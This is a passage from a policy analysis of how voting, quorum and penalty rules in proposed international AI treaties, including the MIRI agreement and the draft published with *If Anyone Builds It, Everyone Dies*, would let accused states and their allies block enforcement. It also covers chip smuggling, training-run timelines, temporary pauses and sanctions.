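An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses majority voting. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and is available on the book's website. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and an Executive Council of 15 members.

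Five Council seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats for each region. Under Article III of the draft, each member would have one vote, and no member would have a veto. Appointing or recalling the agency's head would require a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority would be enough for most other decisions, including those on inspections, findings and penalties.

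The MIRI agreement is a revision of this draft, and many of the articles are nearly identical. The main differences are in who decides.

| | Draft treaty with the book | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can accuse | Any party | Any party |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | 15-member Council, by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Who finds a violation and chooses the penalty | 15-member Council, by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
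| Does an accused Council member vote on its own case? | Yes | Yes |
| Allies an accused Council member needs to block a finding | 7 by voting no, or 5 by staying away | None |
| Who can use force without a Council vote | Any party with credible evidence | Any party with credible evidence |

None of the 15 articles in the book's draft treaty bars an accused state from voting on its own case. Such a bar would make no difference in a 15-member body that decides by simple majority. The omission may be accidental, since the drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise the text.

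A more serious gap is that Article III usually does not specify what kind of majority it means. If it means a majority of all 15 members, a finding always needs eight votes, and abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If it means a majority of the votes cast, six votes could be enough at a meeting of ten members. Only the rule for technical changes, such as a new limit on training, refers to members "present and voting", so a lawyer for an accused state could argue that the drafters left the phrase out of the general rule on purpose.

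The conference of all parties has a vague role. It "considers" compliance matters that the Council reports to it, but under Article XI only the Council can make findings and impose penalties. The draft also doesn't specify what majority the conference needs for its decisions. So if the Council failed to act, it is unclear whether the conference could take over the case, as the League's Assembly did when Japan invaded Manchuria.

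As in the MIRI agreement, an accused state would also have to approve the inspectors who visit its territory. A majority of the Council could order an inspection over the state's objection, but the state could then reject the people chosen to carry it out.

### Breaking the quorum

The Council in the book's draft needs two thirds of its members, or 10 of 15, to hold a valid meeting, so it can do nothing if six stay away. An accused member could therefore stop a case by boycotting the meeting with five allies, whereas it would need seven allies to defeat the case in a vote. If the accused state had no seat, it would need six friendly members to stay away.

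Excluding the accused state would not stop its allies from blocking a decision by staying away. If the treaty left that state out of the quorum as well as the vote, the Council would have 14 eligible members. Two thirds of 14 is 9.33, so at least 10 would still have to attend, and five absent allies would again be enough to prevent a quorum.

A boycott could stop much more than one case, because the same quorum applies when the Council approves the secretariat's recommendations, proposes the budget and appoints the agency's head. No group tried a boycott in the recent votes on Syria and Iran in the OPCW and the IAEA, but those votes did not threaten any great power's own technology. A government that thought its lead in AI was at risk would have a stronger motive, and the five permanent members would need only one elected member to join their boycott.

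The agency could continue some of its work without a Council quorum. Its head can make urgent changes to the training limits for 30 days, after which the changes lapse unless the Council approves them. The agency can also order a pause in a training run, and a state must switch off its AI hardware if the agency decides that it cannot verify how the state is using that hardware. The draft does not specify which part of the agency makes these decisions. If the secretariat can make them, it could stop a suspected violation without a Council vote, even while the Council is unable to meet, which might make this the most useful enforcement power in the draft.

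### Why the later draft restored the veto

Under the book's draft, no state could veto a punishment, which is close to what Baruch demanded in 1946. The later MIRI agreement gives a veto to the United States and China, the two countries whose AI programmes matter most. Scher and colleagues justify this by "underlying geopolitical realities", arguing that no agreement can work without both countries and that neither would join one that ignored its interests. They also leave most of the inspecting to the two countries' own intelligence services, and require the Technical Body to give those services all its information.

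This makes it more likely that both governments would sign. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to let a majority punish it, and an American president would have similar doubts about a council on which the United States had one vote in 15. Independent verification is also useful without a common ruling, because each government can see whether the other is complying. But other parties would depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them, and could not obtain a finding against either.

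Neither text's voting rules would be easy to change later. Under the book's draft, every party must accept a change to the voting rules, although a change that the Council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. Under the MIRI agreement, amendments need consensus on the Council. A state that expected to be accused could therefore block a new exclusion rule under the book's draft, and the United States or China could block one under the MIRI agreement.

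## Could a few allies still block enforcement of an AI agreement?

Whether a few allies could block enforcement depends mostly on the voting rule. Suppose an AI agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI agreement. State X accuses state A of using 10,000 advanced chips to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. Inspectors find that A's electricity use fits the accusation, but A refuses to show them its training records. Two allies of A, B and C, insist that the chips were only running existing AI services. The evidence is the same under every rule below.

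### A council of two

If A and X are the only voting members and decisions need consensus, A can block the finding without help from its allies, as either power could under the MIRI agreement. X would then probably act alone, using trade restrictions or sabotage.

If the agreement excludes A, X can both accuse A and convict it. B and C have no seats, so they cannot prevent this. They would probably dismiss the ruling as X's opinion and go on trading with A, and neutral governments would find it hard to say B and C were wrong.

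If A were excluded and consensus were still required, a third member would decide the case alone, because X would presumably support its own accusation. A and X would therefore disagree over who should get the seat. If B got it, B could block a finding against A.

### Thirty parties under consensus

Now suppose the agreement has 30 parties and uses consensus minus one. With A excluded, any one of the other 29 states can block the finding by objecting. B and C can each do this alone, so X gains nothing by winning over only one of them. The allies would not need a further plan, though they might offer a mild statement of concern to make their objection look reasonable.

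Joint exclusion helps only if the parties have grounds to exclude both allies. If A ran part of the training in B's data centres, B faces an accusation on the same facts and loses its vote. That leaves 28 states voting, and C can still block the decision. If a court finds that C promised to acquit A regardless of the evidence, C loses its vote too, leaving 27.

A single state can still block, but that state can no longer be B or C. The allies would look for a government that wants a loan or cheap computing power, or one that dislikes X. If each of the 27 has the same rough 2% chance of objecting as in the earlier 20-party example, the chance that none would object is about 58%.

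### Thirty parties under other rules

A two-thirds majority of the 29 eligible parties is 20 votes, so ten states can block a finding. B and C need eight more. Abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against, so the allies could ask eight governments to stay out of a quarrel between larger powers, without having to persuade them that A was innocent.

Recent votes suggest that blocking would often work if decisions needed a two-thirds majority of all eligible parties. Under that rule, the IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran would have fallen five votes short. The 2026 decision to report Iran would have passed only if the member that owed money did not count towards the total. The IAEA deals with a different subject, so applying its results to AI is an inference, but the rule is clearly demanding.

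Under reverse voting, if two thirds of the 29 states must vote to stop a penalty, B and C need 18 others to vote openly with them. They would almost certainly fail, so they would look for an earlier decision to block, such as the appointment of the inspectors whose report triggers the penalty.

Reverse voting can also harm innocent states. A penalty stands if just ten of the 29 states decline to stop it, so X and nine allies could keep sanctions on A in place even if the other 19 wanted to lift them. That would be intolerable if X could start the process just by accusing A, so it would have to begin with a report by inspectors who do not answer to X.

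| Rule | Eligible voters | Votes needed for the decision | Smallest blocking coalition | Can B and C block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of two, A votes | 2 | 2 | 1 | A blocks it without them |
| Council of two, A excluded | 1 | 1 | 1 (X itself) | No |
| Consensus minus one | 29 | No objection | 1 | Yes, either of them alone |
| Joint exclusion of A and B | 28 | No objection | 1 | Yes, C alone |
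| Joint exclusion of A, B and C | 27 | No objection | 1 | No, but any other state can |
| Two thirds of eligible parties | 29 | 20 | 10 | Only with eight other states |
| Reverse voting, two thirds to stop | 29 | None | 20 | Only with 18 other states |

### Which states could enforce a penalty

The 30 parties have equal votes, but very few of them could impose a penalty with much effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Using Epoch's data, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips, but many were slower models.

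Chinese sources describe a narrower gap. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quoted the engineer Wu Hequan, who put the American share of "global computing capacity" at 46% and China's at 21%. That measure may include computers not used for AI, which would explain much of the difference between the estimates.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, in the Taiwanese company TSMC, yet Taiwan might have no vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the AI agreement without being a party to it, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty under an inspection arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would then be bound by a chip embargo it had no part in deciding on, even though it would be the most important participant.

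A chip embargo could hurt China much more than the United States. If the accused state is China, the United States and Taiwan could do it serious harm. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. If the accused state is the United States, 20 governments could vote for an embargo and change very little, because the United States already has most of the chips and Nvidia is an American company. Taiwan could stop deliveries, but it relies on American military support.

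The United States would still have something to lose. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and Wu reports that in September 2026 Washington was still trying to restore shipments to appropriate levels. China did this without anyone's vote, just as the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022.

Giving states votes in proportion to their compute would recognize these differences but make it easier to shield an ally. Suppose a penalty needed the support of states with 65% of the compute held by eligible parties. The United States alone could block a penalty against any of its allies. In a case against the United States, whose own share would be excluded, China would hold about 10 of the remaining 28 percentage points, or 36%, just enough to block a penalty.

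### When an ally keeps supplying chips

Suppose 20 states vote to cut off A's chips, but B, which lost the vote, keeps supplying them. American export controls are the closest evidence of what would happen. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone.

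Malaysia is one likely route for smuggling chips to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This does not implicate the Malaysian government. But if smuggling on this scale is possible without official help, a government that wanted to help A could presumably do much more.

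B could also keep the chips at home and let A use them over the internet. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. An embargo on shipments to A would not affect this kind of arrangement unless it also covered rented computing.

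The effect of such leaks depends on what the sanction is for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state that had 10% of the total and received no new chips would have about 3% a year later. If smuggling increased its stock by half, it would have about 4.5%. So B's help would not keep A from falling far behind, and that prospect might be enough to make A negotiate.

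But a banned training run needs only a small part of a large state's chips. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, China has about two million, and the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical case would be 0.5% of that. A could use chips it already had, so even a perfect embargo would not stop the run.

The agreement could at least make B's help a separate violation. Under the MIRI text, a party must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, and must not permit a banned run anywhere in its jurisdiction. A host that knowingly rented its chips for A's run would be as guilty as A. Comparing importers' and exporters' customs records, as Juniewicz did, would help find undeclared shipments.

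The parties would still have to judge B, and under consensus A's other ally could block a decision against B. Outside the meeting, the parties have more influence over B if it buys its own chips from states that voted for the penalty, since those states could stop supplying B until it stopped supplying A. This would work against most governments, because so few make advanced chips, but it would work badly against the United States.

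### Voting during a training run

Whether a slow vote matters depends on how many chips the violator uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months, but a run near the MIRI limit can be much shorter. The table assumes H100 chips working at half their rated speed.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
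|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 23 days | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 234 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than six years | 234 days | 23 days |

A's run takes 23 days. By comparison, the EU took 232 days from the first notice to decide to withhold money from Hungary, which was fast for an international penalty. The OPCW took a year to suspend Syria's rights after investigators blamed it for chemical attacks. Even the MIRI agreement gives an accused state five days to explain itself, long enough for A to finish two runs of 10^24 FLOP.

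A few weeks' delay would therefore help A as much as a veto. B and C could cause that delay without defeating a finding, by making reasonable-looking requests for another technical report, a translation, or time to consult their governments.

A late decision could still take away the chips A needs for a larger run, or deter other states. But a trained model is a set of files that A can copy, and inspectors could not easily prove that no copy remained. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before training ends. Afterwards, officials would have to control how people use a model as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive measures.

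The order to stop A's chips therefore has to be quick. The parties could take longer to decide on the finding and the penalty if the chips were idle in the meantime.

### Would a great power join?

Many people who have thought about these rules doubt that a great power would join a regime in which its rivals could convict it. They usually cite the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, although the Soviets probably had other reasons too.

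The stakes in AI make the objection stronger. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made that prediction in September 2026 and described AI as a strategic contest with China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. An American president who accepted that would also have to let other countries decide whether the United States had kept its promise.

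Supporters of a stricter regime can reply that a treaty protects nobody if its members cannot rule against the strongest among them. The United States and China have received about 82% of new AI compute since 2022. If members could rule against every state except those two, most of the danger would be beyond enforcement. Smaller states would accept inspections and limits on their industries but have no way to establish that the United States or China had cheated.

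Great powers gave up the ability to block rulings against themselves when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the WTO. They might accept something similar for AI, but this inference is fairly weak. The penalties available to the OPCW, which implements the convention, are mild, and the United States has left the WTO's Appellate Body unable to hear appeals by blocking appointments to it.

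Both sides overstate their case. A regime that could not find the United States or China in violation might still let each verify what the other was doing. If that kept both from racing, it would protect other countries too. The regime would also restrain all other countries, which matters more than one might think from the 82% figure. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up with the current frontier.

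In 1946 the Soviet Union objected much less to majority decisions about inspection than to majority decisions about punishment. Those who expect great powers to refuse tend to treat every kind of judgment alike. If AI is similar, a great power might accept outside inspection, and perhaps even an adverse finding, more readily than a penalty. This is also an inference, but negotiators could use it.

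A government's answer would also depend on who else had a vote. Under the two-thirds rule, ten of 30 parties can block a finding. The United States could probably count on that many friends, so the rule is safer for it than it sounds. China has more reason to worry, since only two states voted with it on Iran in 2025. But under the two-thirds rule, the states that abstained or did not vote would have helped it block that finding. China might therefore accept a rule that requires a majority of all eligible parties but refuse one that requires only a majority of the votes cast.

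Neither the US nor China is close to this choice. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described mistrust and competition as obstacles even to a system for reporting AI incidents. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side explained how the two presidents' November agreement on military AI would work. The two governments would probably have to agree on how to check compliance before they could agree on who should judge a breach. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, considered several ways to check AI commitments and concluded that finding practical methods acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing.

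### Separate thresholds

If great powers fear penalties more than inspections, the agreement could make penalties harder to approve. The thresholds below are illustrative numbers for the 30-party case, and the combination is untested.

| Decision | Rule | Other states B and C need to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the parties other than A and X vote to stop it | 19 |
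| Finding of violation | 15 of 29 | 13 |
| Penalty | 20 of 29 | 8 |

A finding takes 15 votes, and the parties should vote only after independent inspectors have reported the facts. This inspection rule comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, although a council applies it there. Supporters of the accusation would still have to persuade neutral states, but a small group could not block a finding. Punishing a breach would take more votes than finding one, whereas under the EU's Article 7, establishing a serious breach takes more votes than punishing it.

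Refusing access should count as a violation by itself. Baker and colleagues note that a state might hide a breach by refusing to cooperate, and that a treaty could treat the refusal as a procedural violation or as a sign of an actual breach. The parties could then find against A for withholding its training records, and they wouldn't need to prove what the records contained. B and C would struggle to deny a refusal that inspectors had witnessed.

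Because penalties have a higher threshold, the allies could concede the finding and look for eight states that think the penalty is too harsh. X might then have to accept a milder one. This is a drawback, but a great power that feared an unfair majority would want this protection, and a sanction backed by only a bare majority might not have the support of enough chip suppliers to work.

The split does not protect the inspectorate itself. Without further rules, B and C would stop contesting A's case and try to leave the inspectors without money or a director. To prevent this, the agreement would need to decide the budget and appointments by majority vote, and set a quorum low enough that a dozen absent states could not block a meeting.

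### Stopping the chips first

A temporary pause would work better than any vote against short training runs. The head of the inspectorate could order a 30-day pause on credible evidence, and the parties could extend it by simple majority. B and C could not prevent the pause, and they could stop an extension only if 13 other states also withheld support. Inspectors would check that the chips were off, which is easier than checking what running chips are doing.

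The cost of a mistaken pause is bearable. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they have a useful life of four years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $6 million, plus whatever the delay costs A's companies. A competitor might gain from that delay, so X should have to compensate A for any accusation it knew was false.

A should have the right to see the evidence and answer it, and to speak before every vote. In most trials the hearing comes before any restriction, but here that would let A finish the run, so the inspectorate could order the pause first and hear A within five days. Evidence from spies would be harder for A to answer, because X may refuse to reveal how it knows about the data centre. One solution is to use secret intelligence to choose where to inspect, and to base findings only on what the inspectors see.

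Some versions of this would work automatically. Governments could build security features into chips that let an outside authority restrict them. Baker and colleagues warn that tools that both verify and enforce could be abused, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If every party had to approve, B could still block it. Requiring approval from any three of five regional inspectors, for example, would prevent one government from shutting down a rival's data centres on its own, and would not give any single ally a veto.

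Penalties also need review dates, and the voting rule at the review matters as much as the date. Ten of the 29 states can end a penalty that needs 20 votes to renew. They can also keep in place a penalty that needs 20 votes to lift, much as a consensus rule helped to keep Yugoslavia out of the OSCE. An agreement could let the suspension of A's voting rights lapse after a year unless renewed, but continue restrictions on its chips until inspectors report that A has complied.

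### When the parties cannot agree on a penalty

If the finding passes but the penalty fails, the agreement could still let any party take measures listed in it, such as stopping chip exports to A or refusing to rent it computing power. B and C could not block these measures because they would not require a vote. Since a handful of countries control the supply of chips, action by two or three of them might achieve more than a sanction supported by 20 others.

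The WTO's rules on retaliation offer a partial model. But it would be much harder to put a monetary value on harm from an illegal training run than on harm to trade, so an AI agreement would do better to limit the kind and length of the measures. The measures should end when inspectors confirm that A has stopped.

Governments would be tempted to use these powers for profit. An American ban on chip sales to A might help American AI companies as much as it helped the agreement. The United States might also give up the ban in a trade deal, and a countermeasure that can be traded away would not deter A for long. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American chip controls as facing a choice between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely.

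These measures are milder than the attacks on data centres that the MIRI agreement permits, which matters if A has nuclear weapons. But states that think a dangerous model is weeks away may not be satisfied with trade restrictions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They think this needs less cooperation than a treaty but carries a high risk of war, and that it is stable only while governments can see and disrupt one another's projects. If B and C blocked every penalty and A continued training, X would have a strong reason to turn to sabotage.
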